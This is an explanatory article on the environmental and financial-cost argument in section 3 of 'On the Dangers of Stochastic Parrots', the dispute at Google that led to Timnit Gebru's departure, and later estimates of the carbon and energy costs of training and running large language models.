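# The Stochastic Parrots argument about the environmental and financial costs of larger language models

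## What the paper argued about the costs of larger models

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is a research paper on the risks of building ever larger language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and much machine translation. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, wrote it with Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student in linguistics, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru and Mitchell had worked at Google, and both say the company fired them, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021).

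Most of the paper concerns training data, bias and whether language models understand language. "Stochastic parrot" is the authors' name for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The argument about electricity, carbon and money takes up only section 3, which is about a page long. The authors nonetheless put this concern first, writing that at the scale of the newest models "the first consideration should be the environmental cost".

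### Language models and their growth

A language model is a system trained to predict pieces of text, such as the next word of a sentence or a missing word. Claude Shannon proposed the idea in 1949, and engineers began building early versions into speech recognition and translation software in the 1980s. A modern model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model, compare each prediction with the actual word, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Using the trained model, for example to write, translate or answer questions, is called inference.

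In about two years the largest models grew more than 4,000-fold by parameter count, as these examples from Bender and colleagues show:

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large version) | Google | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| MegatronLM | NVIDIA | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
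| Switch-C | Google | 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 745 GB |

Developers kept scaling up their language models because doing so improved performance. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that prediction error falls as a power law with model size, quantity of data and amount of computation, and some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by the same proportion. Returns were therefore predictable, but each further cut of that proportion required another tenfold increase in computation.

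That computation takes electricity. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, training the model took several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of its predecessor, GPT-2. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. Specialized chips (GPUs or Google's TPUs) do this work, and a developer must buy them or rent them by the hour.

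Section 3 takes its cost figures from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing). They multiplied the hardware's power draw by the hours of training, added an allowance for cooling and other overhead, and converted the electricity into CO2e, the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect as all the greenhouse gases emitted. The conversion depends heavily on how the electricity was generated. Coal power emits about 820 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour and hydropower about 24, according to Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning*.

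### The premises

Bender and colleagues do not number their steps, but their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Larger language models cost more carbon and more money.
2. Climate harm reaches marginalized communities first, meaning groups with little wealth or power, in poor countries and within rich ones.
3. The benefits of the models go mostly to people who are well-off and speak well-served languages.
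4. The high cost shuts poorer researchers out of the field.

Therefore researchers should weigh these costs first, before they decide what to build, and should make energy efficiency a priority.

For its first premise, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* relies on two of Strubell's estimates: 284 tons of CO2 for one automated search for a better model design, and about $150,000 of computing for a gain of 0.1 points in translation quality. Even if those numbers are right, the premise needs correcting, because parameter count is a poor guide to cost. Switch-C is a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing component sends each piece of text to one of many sub-networks and the rest stay idle. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer report in *Switch Transformers* (2021) that it performs 890 billion operations per sequence of text, while T5-XXL, an older Google model with less than a hundredth of the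 parameters, performs 6.3 trillion. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that training GShard, a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters, used about 55 times less energy than training GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Bender and colleagues write that "environmental impact scales with model size", which is true of total computation but not of the parameter counts they tabulate. More computation still improved quality, however, so developers still had an incentive to use more of it. Fedus and colleagues found that Switch-C did worse on a question-answering test than a related model with a quarter of the parameters and several times the computation per word.

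"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites the literature on environmental racism, the pattern in which pollution and climate harm fall most heavily on racial minorities and poorer peoples. To illustrate who benefits from language technology, it describes the buyer of a Google Home, an Amazon Alexa or an Apple device with Siri as someone with money to spare who comfortably speaks a variety of language the product can handle. When the paper appeared, over 90% of the world's languages, with more than a billion speakers in total, had little or no support from language technology.

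In the paper's central example, Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that residents of the Maldives, a country likely to be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people recently affected by floods in Sudan should suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody is producing similar models for Dhivehi (the language of the Maldives) or Sudanese Arabic. In slides for a talk later that year, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) stated directly that these communities rarely see the benefits of large models because developers do not build them for their languages.

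The example identifies who benefits from large models and who bears the environmental harm, but the authors don't estimate how much flooding or sea-level rise any model caused. It also leaves open how to repair the unfairness. Training a giant Dhivehi model would spread the benefit but also add to carbon emissions. The authors prefer work like Masakhane, a project in which participants develop machine translation for African languages, because it does not involve amassing terabytes of data. They point out that most languages could not supply that much text anyway.

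"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues in its introduction that increasing the environmental and financial costs of language models "doubly punishes" marginalized communities, which are most likely to suffer the environmental consequences and least likely to benefit from the progress. Missing out on a benefit is not obviously a punishment, and the phrase makes full sense only alongside a claim in the paper's conclusion. There, the paper argues that financial costs create barriers that limit who can contribute to the research and which languages can benefit from the most advanced techniques. On that reading, the growth of models harms these communities twice, because it worsens their climate through carbon emissions and makes the technology too expensive to develop for their languages.

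Strubell and colleagues had already made the case about access, using the logs of one of their own projects, a system for analyzing sentence structure. Training it once would cost $52 to $175 in rented computing, but developing it took 4,789 training jobs over about six months, at an estimated $103,000 to $350,000. They argue that researchers with good ideas but no such budget must work on something else, while well-funded groups pull further ahead. UW News wrote that the expense could leave out smaller developers outside the United States, Canada, Europe and China.

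The argument also relies on a moral principle that the authors never state, roughly that people who gain from an activity should not push its costs onto people who do not. Without that principle, a reader who only adds up total gains and harms could accept all four premises and still favor larger models if the gains were big enough. Bender's reply, in the interview with UW News, is that anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis must ask "who's getting the benefit and who's paying the cost".

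### Renewable energy and inference

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that running the computers on clean power would not eliminate the environmental cost of larger models. Most of the cloud companies' electricity was not renewable. Renewable sources also do environmental damage of their own, and the paper cites a news report that 14 million trees were felled in Scotland to make way for wind farms. Finally, data centers take green energy away from other uses. Strubell and colleagues had earlier suggested that the energy might be better spent heating a family's home.

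In the 2017 figures that Strubell's team used, renewables supplied 17% of Amazon's cloud electricity and 32% of Microsoft's, but 56% of Google's. A data center that draws on a fixed supply of green energy leaves less for other users. This effect is smaller if the company's money pays for turbines that nobody would otherwise have built. Bender and colleagues cite a large Microsoft wind deal in the Netherlands as their example but do not discuss whether it paid for such turbines.

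Strubell's figures cover training only. "Stochastic Parrots" warns in section 3 that for models in commercial use, the cost of inference "might greatly outweigh that of training in the long run", and this point has held up well. Henderson and colleagues went further, calling the cost of training insignificant compared with the lifetime cost of answering millions of requests a day.

OpenAI estimated that generating 100 pages with GPT-3 takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, and *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* gives the energy used to train it as 1,287 megawatt-hours. At those rates, inference would overtake training after roughly 320 million pages, which a million users asking for one page a day would reach in under eleven months. OpenAI offered its figure as reassurance, since heavy use spreads the training energy over more pages, but total energy use still rises with every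 page. Bender and colleagues accept that a model that takes a lot of energy to train may be the better choice if it takes little to run, which complicates a simple rule against energy-intensive training.

### The remedies

Nearly all of the paper's remedies come from earlier work, and they are aimed at researchers more than at companies or regulators. The first is fuller reporting. Strubell's team wanted authors to publish training time and a model's sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, so that others could judge how many trial runs they would have to pay for. Two groups had since released software that measures energy use and estimates emissions automatically. One of them, Henderson and colleagues, sampled 100 papers from a leading machine learning conference in 2019 and found that one measured energy and none reported carbon. They also calculated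 that one of the cheapest remedies, moving a job to a region with cleaner electricity, could cut its emissions by a factor of up to 30.

Lottick, Susai and colleagues (2019) presented the other tool in *Energy Usage Reports*. They had expected accuracy to rise with energy use, which would partly have justified the more complex models. In their tests on small classification programs, however, using more energy often did not improve accuracy. Those programs were far simpler than any language model, so the result supports measuring the trade-off but is weak evidence about what it would be for GPT-3.

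Bender and colleagues also want efficiency to count when researchers judge each other's work. They follow Roy Schwartz and colleagues, who had coined the term "Green AI" for research that yields new results while taking account of the computing it consumes. Schwartz's group had found that most papers in a sample from major conferences claimed better accuracy alone as their main contribution. The computation behind the largest models had by then grown 300,000-fold in six years. A 2025 review, also titled *Green AI*, found that researchers still widely cite Schwartz's definition as the standard one. How to measure efficiency is less settled. Schwartz's group favored counting arithmetic operations, but Henderson and colleagues found in tests on image classifiers that this count often bore no relation to the energy used.

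The proposed remedy for premise 4 is public computing. Strubell and colleagues proposed a government-funded cloud for academics. They calculated that buying the hardware for their own project would have cost about $145,000 plus electricity, roughly half the cost of renting it on demand, and other projects could have used the machines afterwards. Bender and colleagues repeat the proposal. It would widen access but would not by itself reduce emissions, and could well increase them by giving more researchers more chips.

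### The claim about size and the claim about fairness

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" compares the emissions from a training run with one person's yearly footprint or a flight across America. It never compares the field's total emissions with any national or global figure, and it does not claim that language models produce a large share of the world's emissions. It recommends shifting effort toward methods that need less data and computing, but does not ask everyone to stop working on large models. Its conclusion calls on researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction", and it discusses how to preserve large models for uses such as automatic captions for deaf people, if they prove necessary there.

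Section 3 combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that the carbon emissions and financial costs are substantial and grow as models grow. The second is that these burdens are unfair because they fall on different people from those who benefit. If the emissions turned out to be tiny, that mismatch could persist, but very little would be at stake. The complaint about unfairness would lose much of its force if good models reached speakers of Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic, though enormous emissions would still be an ordinary environmental problem. Poorer researchers would be excluded whatever the emissions, because they could not afford the computing even if the data center ran entirely on hydropower.

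## The dispute at Google over the paper

Five of the paper's seven original authors worked at Google, and in November 2020 the company ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She lost her job in the argument that followed. When Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, explained the decision to his staff, his first example of the paper's faults came from section 3.

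### From the first draft to Gebru's exit

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team of about a dozen researchers. Simonite (2021) reported in Wired, in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, that in September 2020 they learned that 40 colleagues had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting anyone from their team. Gebru later told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that she asked Bender for a paper to pass on because other Google employees were asking her team what to watch for in such models. Bender had none, and the two decided to write one.

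Bender and Gebru recruited McMillan-Major, Mitchell and three more Google researchers (Ben Hutchinson, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran). All seven worked toward an October 7 deadline for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Bender and colleagues state in a later timeline that the paper cleared "pub-approve", Google's internal check on outside publications, before they submitted it. They also sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Gebru told Dean about the draft that October, and he replied that the subject was not his area but he would learn from reading it.

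On November 19, in a video meeting called at short notice, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, gave Gebru until November 27 to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues. Gebru asked who had objected and what she could change. On Thanksgiving Day, November 26, her manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send her. By Gebru's account and notes, the unnamed reviewers thought the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. They also said that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described, and they proposed no specific edits.

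Gebru sent back a six-page response the next day. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia replied on Monday, November 30, by asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names.

On December 1 Gebru wrote two emails. In the first she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to make sure her team was stable. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI lab and their allies. In it she accused the company of silencing marginalized voices and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them.

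Kacholia replied on December 2. She refused the conditions and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She also told Gebru that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. In tweets quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, she gave her terms as being that if Google could not meet her conditions, "then I can work on a last date" after her vacation. The email in which she set those terms was still unpublished when DatacenterDynamics covered the dispute, so outsiders could not check its wording. But both sides agree that her departure was conditional and was to happen later, and Kacholia's reply shows that Google chose the date. Whatever its status in employment law, that is closer to a dismissal than to an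 accepted resignation, because Google did not accept the terms on which she had offered to leave.

### Dean's objection to section 3

Dean told his staff in an email the next morning that the paper had not met Google's bar for publication because it "ignored too much relevant research". Platformer reproduced the email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote, for example, that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work "showing much greater efficiencies", and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent research on reducing it.

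Simonite reports that Dean repeated the first example so often inside Google that researchers joked that his tombstone would read "I have an objection to Parrots section three".

The complaint was at best partly accurate. Bender gave a reporter a copy of the draft, which mentioned several efforts to reduce the size of language models and the computing power they need, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. The authors argued that these efforts had not gone far enough. The draft had 128 references, and Bender said she was open to adding more.

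In the published version, Bender and colleagues cite work on distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and quantization (storing a model's numbers with less precision), as well as workshops on efficient language processing. But those techniques mostly reduce the computation needed to run a finished model, while the figures in section 3 concern training. A reviewer could reasonably have asked for more on efficient training. Dean named no papers in his email, so readers could not tell which work he had in mind.

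The cost argument seems to have changed little between draft and publication. The draft already relied on Strubell's estimates, and VentureBeat, which obtained its own copy, found that it also included the argument about environmental racism. The clearest differences in the published version are the changed author list and the addition of Switch-C.

Even a justified complaint about citations would not normally stop a paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The authors also had time to add any missing citations, since the final text for the conference was not due until January 22, 2021.

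Dean made a more serious charge at a staff meeting on February 19, 2021. He said he welcomed research on technology's environmental costs but objected to citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better statistics and Google's own efforts to cut emissions. Reuters heard a recording, and BusinessLIVE published its account as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Adding a reference would not correct an error that large. But Dean had not mentioned a wrong figure in his December email, and Google did not publish its detailed case for the correction until April 2021, in a paper that Dean co-wrote and Strubell replied to. Gebru told Reuters that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source, which made it a normal source to use but did not make the number correct.

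### Google's account

Google also objected to how the authors had handled the review process. Dean wrote that they shared the paper one day before its deadline, although the company requires two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. A team from several parts of the company then examined it and, according to Dean, told the authors why it fell short. He said elsewhere that Google wanted its internal review to rival that of academic journals.

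The dates support Dean's claim of short notice. Vice reports that Gebru requested internal review on October 7, the same day that Bender gives as the conference deadline. It is less clear how much the lateness mattered, because Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group, published data indicating that most approvals came just before the deadline and that 41% came after it. Dean also acknowledged that someone at Google approved the paper, but he didn't name the person.

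Dean objected that Gebru had demanded to know who he and Kacholia had consulted and exactly what feedback each person gave, and that she had urged hundreds of colleagues to abandon diversity programs. Google told Simonite that managers held back details partly because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company. One Google researcher described her behavior as "very far outside the norm" and said some colleagues avoided certain topics for fear of being drawn into arguments about race and gender. Simonite found that even people who criticized Gebru's conduct thought Google had handled the matter badly.

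### Competing explanations

Many outside researchers suspected that Google was protecting a product. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, points out that BERT helped power Google's search engine and ran best on chips that customers could rent only from Google's cloud business. Cloud companies profit when customers train large models, so advice to use less computing was not in Google's commercial interest. Kahn also gives a reason to doubt this motive, which is that OpenAI had raised some of the same environmental and bias problems in its own paper on GPT-3, even though that was its only commercial product.

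Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in December 2020 that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review that year and had asked researchers on at least three other papers not to cast its technology in a negative light. A manager told one group to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The reporters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this review.

Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, later complained to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had changed "dangers" to "risks" and "concerns" to "considerations" in a paper on how language models leak their training data. Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone, and said it had edited the paper thoroughly after finding some legal terms used inaccurately. In these cases, Google edited the papers and let them be published. Gebru had expected it to do the same with hers, and a general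 wish for good publicity does not explain why Google chose to have it retracted instead.

Some people Simonite interviewed blamed a turf battle between Gebru's team and other responsible-AI groups that had closer ties to Google's product teams. Two such groups attended the September meeting and Gebru's team did not, which fits this explanation, but the theory is otherwise guesswork.

Gebru had been in conflict with Google before the paper. She joined the 2018 employee walkout over sexual harassment, and in 2019 she and Mitchell helped circulate a document about the treatment of women in Google's research teams. She also hired a lawyer after Google declined to defend her against a defamation claim. She believed the company reviewed her work differently because she is a Black woman. Asked whether the paper explained everything, she told MIT Technology Review, "I don't think the end result was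 just about this paper."

Google ended Gebru's employment after she had set conditions and criticized the company to colleagues, and Kacholia cited both in her reply. Section 3 played no direct part in that decision. Google's earlier decision to block the paper is harder to explain. Dean's objection to section 3 may have been sincere, but a gap in the citations is a weak reason to retract a paper its authors were offering to revise. The objections that Bengio read out, about the bleak picture and Google's own products, suggest that Google was also concerned about its image, though the public knows of them only from Gebru. Simonite could not establish who made the decision. Google investigated Gebru's exit but did not release the findings, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021).

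### Protest, publication and Mitchell's dismissal

By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a letter calling the episode "unprecedented research censorship". The next day the Ethical AI team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fortune (2020) reports that they asked him to offer Gebru a more senior job, to have Dean and Kacholia apologize, and to commit the company publicly to academic integrity.

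FAccT accepted the paper on December 22. Its main reviewers did not know who had written it and had finished before the story broke, so the publicity could not have influenced their verdict. The acceptance counts against Dean's view that the work was unfit to publish, although conference reviewers seldom recalculate the figures that a survey takes from other papers.

In January, Google still did not allow its employees to be named as authors. Hutchinson, Díaz and Prabhakaran are missing from the published author list, and Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", perhaps an allusion to the title of Gebru's six-page response, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". Mitchell later said through a lawyer that her name was removed because of a company order.

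By then Mitchell was under investigation. According to Simonite's sources, she had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January and fired her on February 19, 2021, the day of Dean's remarks about the factor of a hundred. It cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Google also said that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

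### Changes to research at Google

Google put Marian Croak, a senior Black engineering executive, in charge of its responsible-AI teams in February 2021 and tied executives' pay to diversity goals. Dean conceded that the "sensitive topics" review had been confusing and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a research director, to clarify the rules. Managers promised a questionnaire by the end of June to assess each project's risks early, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. But a Google source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial subjects would now need more input from lawyers and product teams.

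Bengio left for Apple, and FAccT dropped Google as a sponsor. In May 2021 Google announced a larger role for language models in its search engine.

Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute and has not changed her account of the dispute. In an online profile advertising her memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, she says Google fired her for writing about the dangers of large language models and for raising awareness of workplace discrimination. She won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). That November, she was still making the environmental case, arguing in a podcast interview that AI data centers take a devastating environmental toll and are not really necessary (Duran, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, 2026).

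## How large the carbon and money costs are

The best-known carbon figure in section 3 of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", 284 tons of CO2e, was about 88 times too high. The paper's concern about emissions has held up better, since by 2025 a single training run was emitting hundreds of times more than that figure. All data centers together still produced less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

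### The estimate of 284 tons

In 2018 a Google team led by David So ran the automated design search behind this figure, a neural architecture search, to improve the Transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use. The team reported that the search took 979 million training steps, but not how much electricity it used. Strubell and colleagues never ran the search themselves. They estimated its emissions from the published details:

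1. The larger of two standard Transformers had taken 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100s, a type of GPU from 2016. At that speed, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours.
2. A machine with eight P100s draws about 1,515 watts, so the search would need roughly 415,000 kilowatt-hours.
3. Cooling and other overhead add to this. Strubell's team multiplied by 1.58, the average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of data centers in 2018, and got 656,347 kilowatt-hours. PUE is a data center's total energy divided by the energy its computers use.
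4. At the US average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the search would have emitted 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons.

Strubell's team estimated that training the larger Transformer once emits 192 pounds of CO2 equivalent, less than 1/3,000 of their figure for the architecture search. Their estimate for training BERT was 1,438 pounds, about three-quarters of one passenger's share of a flight between New York and San Francisco. Bender and colleagues write that Strubell's team "trained" a Transformer with architecture search, which makes the emissions from a rare research project look typical of training a model.

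Journalists made the same mistake more often, usually by citing the comparison with the lifetime emissions of five cars. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), including Strubell, trace the confusion to a widely shared tweet by one of the 2019 paper's authors. In April 2025, the team checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 9% still said training a language model emits as much carbon as five cars.

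### Google's correction

Google's April 2021 correction, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, which So co-wrote with Dean and others, explains the gap in two steps.

The larger error was assuming that So's team had trained full-size models during the search. To save time, the team had tested designs on a small stand-in task. They used the smaller Transformer, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and processed an eighth as much text per step. Correcting for both differences cuts the estimate 18.7-fold, from 284 tons to 15.2.

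The rest of the gap came from Google's equipment. Its TPUs did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the P100s, and its data center in Georgia had a PUE of 1.10. That brings the total down to 3.2 tons.

The energy estimate fell by the same factor of 88 as the carbon estimate, from 656 megawatt-hours to 7.5, so cleaner electricity does not explain the drop. The Georgia power was slightly dirtier than the US average that Strubell's team had assumed. In *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, a podcast episode, Bender and Hanna (2023) interviewed Strubell and Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, about the dispute. Luccioni suggested that critics were relying on Google's cleaner grid and that the energy use would still be huge, which was not true of this search.

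Strubell replied to Dean in a Twitter thread that the estimates were "completely reasonable given the information we had available" in 2019, and argued that Google's numbers were more correct mainly because Google had private data. This is a good defense of the smaller error, because Google had not published how much power its TPUs drew, and Strubell's team had left the energy and carbon columns for TPUs blank for that reason. It is a weaker defense of the larger error, since So's paper did describe the stand-in task. Strubell's team had even used the smaller Transformer's speed to calculate the search's TPU hours, but the larger one's speed to calculate its GPU hours. Google's researchers conceded that So's paper scattered the necessary details over several subsections, and they later called the faulty estimates "understandable".

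Strubell also replied that an error about one Google project is little evidence about the much larger models that companies have trained since. Google's own paper supports this. At Strubell's suggestion, it included data on five recent large models, which put training GPT-3 at 552 tons, nearly twice the disputed 284 tons. Google's four models ranged from 4 to 96 tons. Section 3 was therefore badly wrong about the architecture search, but its figure was a fair indication of the emissions from training the largest model of 2020.

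### The $150,000 for a tenth of a point

"Stochastic Parrots" puts the cost of a 0.1 gain in BLEU at $150,000. BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches human ones. The cost figure is based on the search's TPU hours, which Strubell's team put at about 32,600, a number that matches Google's records.

The price per hour is less certain. Strubell's team assumed a price of $1.35 to $4.50 per TPU hour, which put the cost of the search at $44,000 to $147,000. But *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) gives $1.35 an hour as the price of four such TPUs. If both of the Strubell team's rates were for four TPUs, the search cost between $11,000 and $37,000.

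So's team also found a smaller design that matched the larger Transformer's accuracy with about 25% less energy. This was the main benefit of the search, and the gain of 0.1 points doesn't measure it. Google calculates that using the new design for Meena, an experimental chatbot, avoided 48.5 tons of emissions, about 15 times what the search produced. This estimate assumes Google would otherwise have trained an equally good Meena with the old design. Even so, a search can easily save more energy than it uses if developers reuse the resulting design a few times.

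### The prediction that training emissions would shrink

Patterson and colleagues went on to make a forecast. If the whole field adopted four practices, they wrote, total emissions from training would level off and then fall by 2030. The practices were:

- efficient designs such as mixtures of experts, which reduce computation 5 to 10 times;
- chips made for machine learning, which do 2 to 5 times more work per watt;
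- cloud data centers, which use 1.4 to 2 times less energy than a company's own server rooms;
- locations with clean electricity, which cut carbon another 5 to 10 times.

GLaM, a language model Google released in 2021, had seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 and better test results, yet training it took 2.8 times less energy. Training also emitted about 14 times less carbon than GPT-3's, mostly because Google trained GLaM in Oklahoma, where electricity produced about a fifth as much carbon per kilowatt-hour.

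There was little evidence that total emissions would follow. Google had measured its machine learning workloads for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and each time they used 10–15% of the company's energy. Patterson and colleagues read this as stability, but Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so a steady share would still mean that machine learning was using more energy. Strubell cites the paper for its measurements but calls the claim in its title unsupported.

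The same data show that the energy used to train individual models is a poor guide to the energy used for training as a whole. Google stressed in *How we're minimizing AI's carbon footprint* that its most computationally demanding models had used less than 0.005% of its electricity. But training of all kinds, including experiments and smaller models, took about two-fifths of its machine learning energy. That was 4–6% of the company's total, roughly a thousand times the share used by those models.

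Since then, the largest training runs have grown much larger. Google reports 1,248 tons of CO2e for its Gemma models and Meta reports 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 models, according to Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's team. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimates 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about 154,000 tons of CO2e and a cost of $490 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 72,816 tons, less than half as much. Epoch AI warns that its estimate depends heavily on vague public statements by xAI, so the true figure could differ a good deal from either.

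| Project | Year | Energy (MWh) | CO2e (metric tons) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, larger version | 2017 | 0.2 | 0.09 | Outside estimate |
| BERT, smaller version | 2018 | 1.5 | 0.65 | Outside estimate |
| Architecture search, as first estimated | 2018 | 656 | 284 | Outside estimate |
| Architecture search, as corrected | 2018 | 7.5 | 3.2 | Developer's data |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1,287 | 552 | Developer's data, US average carbon |
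| Llama 3 models | 2024 | – | 11,390 | Developer's report |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 310,000 | 73,000–154,000 | Outside estimates |

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, training Grok 4 used between a third and a half as much energy as all of Google's machine learning training in 2020.

Most of the increase in emissions from GPT-3 to Grok 4 comes from the amount of computation. xAI ran its data center mainly on gas turbines, so it arguably did not meet the forecast's condition. But on the Oklahoma electricity that Google used for GLaM, Grok 4 would still have emitted about 27,000 tons, some 50 times as much as GPT-3.

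Grok 4 does not seem to be an exception. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. The final training run also uses only a minority of developers' research and development computation (less than a quarter at the three companies Epoch AI examined), so figures like those in the table leave out most of the computation behind a new model.

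The forecast runs to 2030, so it could still come true. Nobody publishes a total for the whole field. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's team found that the share of notable models whose developers reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022, and that by early 2025 most developers released nothing that outsiders could use to estimate them. For the largest models, though, emissions have so far risen, while Google's authors predicted a fall.

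Whether such numbers are large depends on what they are compared with. In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, the blogger Masley uses a high estimate of 15,000 tons for GPT-4, partly to allow for failed runs. He questions whether it makes sense to compare that total with one person's footprint, since divided among 50 million users it would be 300 grams each. This is a fair point about any one user's responsibility, but it doesn't reduce the total emissions.

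### Using the models

A single answer uses little energy. In August 2025 Google reported that the median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, which Dean compared to nine seconds of television, according to TBPN Digest's *Google publishes Gemini inference energy data to counter AI environmental backlash* (2025). Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

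Both are far below the 3 watt-hours that many journalists have quoted for a ChatGPT request. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's team found that this number combines a 2009 figure for Google searches with an offhand remark made in 2023 by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no inside knowledge of OpenAI.

Google's number is also limited because it covers only text and, as a median, doesn't measure the heaviest requests. AI agents, which work through long tasks such as writing software, process and generate more text than a chatbot does and compute for longer. Willison reports on his weblog that the French company Mistral took a broader approach and published a life-cycle total of 20,400 tons for its model Mistral Large 2 after 18 months of use, along with 1.14 grams for a typical answer.

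The energy used per message is a poor guide to the total. By a rough calculation, a billion people each sending ten messages a day at 0.6 watt-hours per message would use about 2.2 terawatt-hours a year, or seven times the energy used to train Grok 4. But Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts. At full load they would use about 259 terawatt-hours a year, and ordinary chat would account for less than 1% of that. Even if the data centers run well below capacity, most of their electricity must go to other uses, such as training, experiments, agents, images and video.

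### The total for data centers

Those 259 terawatt-hours also give a rough ceiling for emissions. At the US average carbon intensity for 2020, they would produce about 111 million tons of CO2e, or 0.3% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. This estimate excludes emissions from making chips and constructing buildings. The estimate is consistent with the International Energy Agency's finding, cited by Ostrovsky, that all data centers cause less than 1% of global CO2 emissions and AI causes only a small part of that. For comparison, air travel causes about 2.5% of global CO2 emissions.

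But the share is growing quickly, and the electricity is not getting cleaner. Ostrovsky writes that data centers got about 60% of their energy from nonrenewable sources in 2020 and about 65% in 2026, as operators installed gas turbines to avoid waiting for grid connections. If current trends continue, AI data centers in the United States could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030, close to the 120 gigawatts that all American industry averaged in 2025.

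Company reports also show rising emissions. According to Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Google reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen 48% since 2019, and Microsoft reported a 29% rise since 2020. These totals cover much more than AI, although Google attributed its increase mainly to data center energy use.

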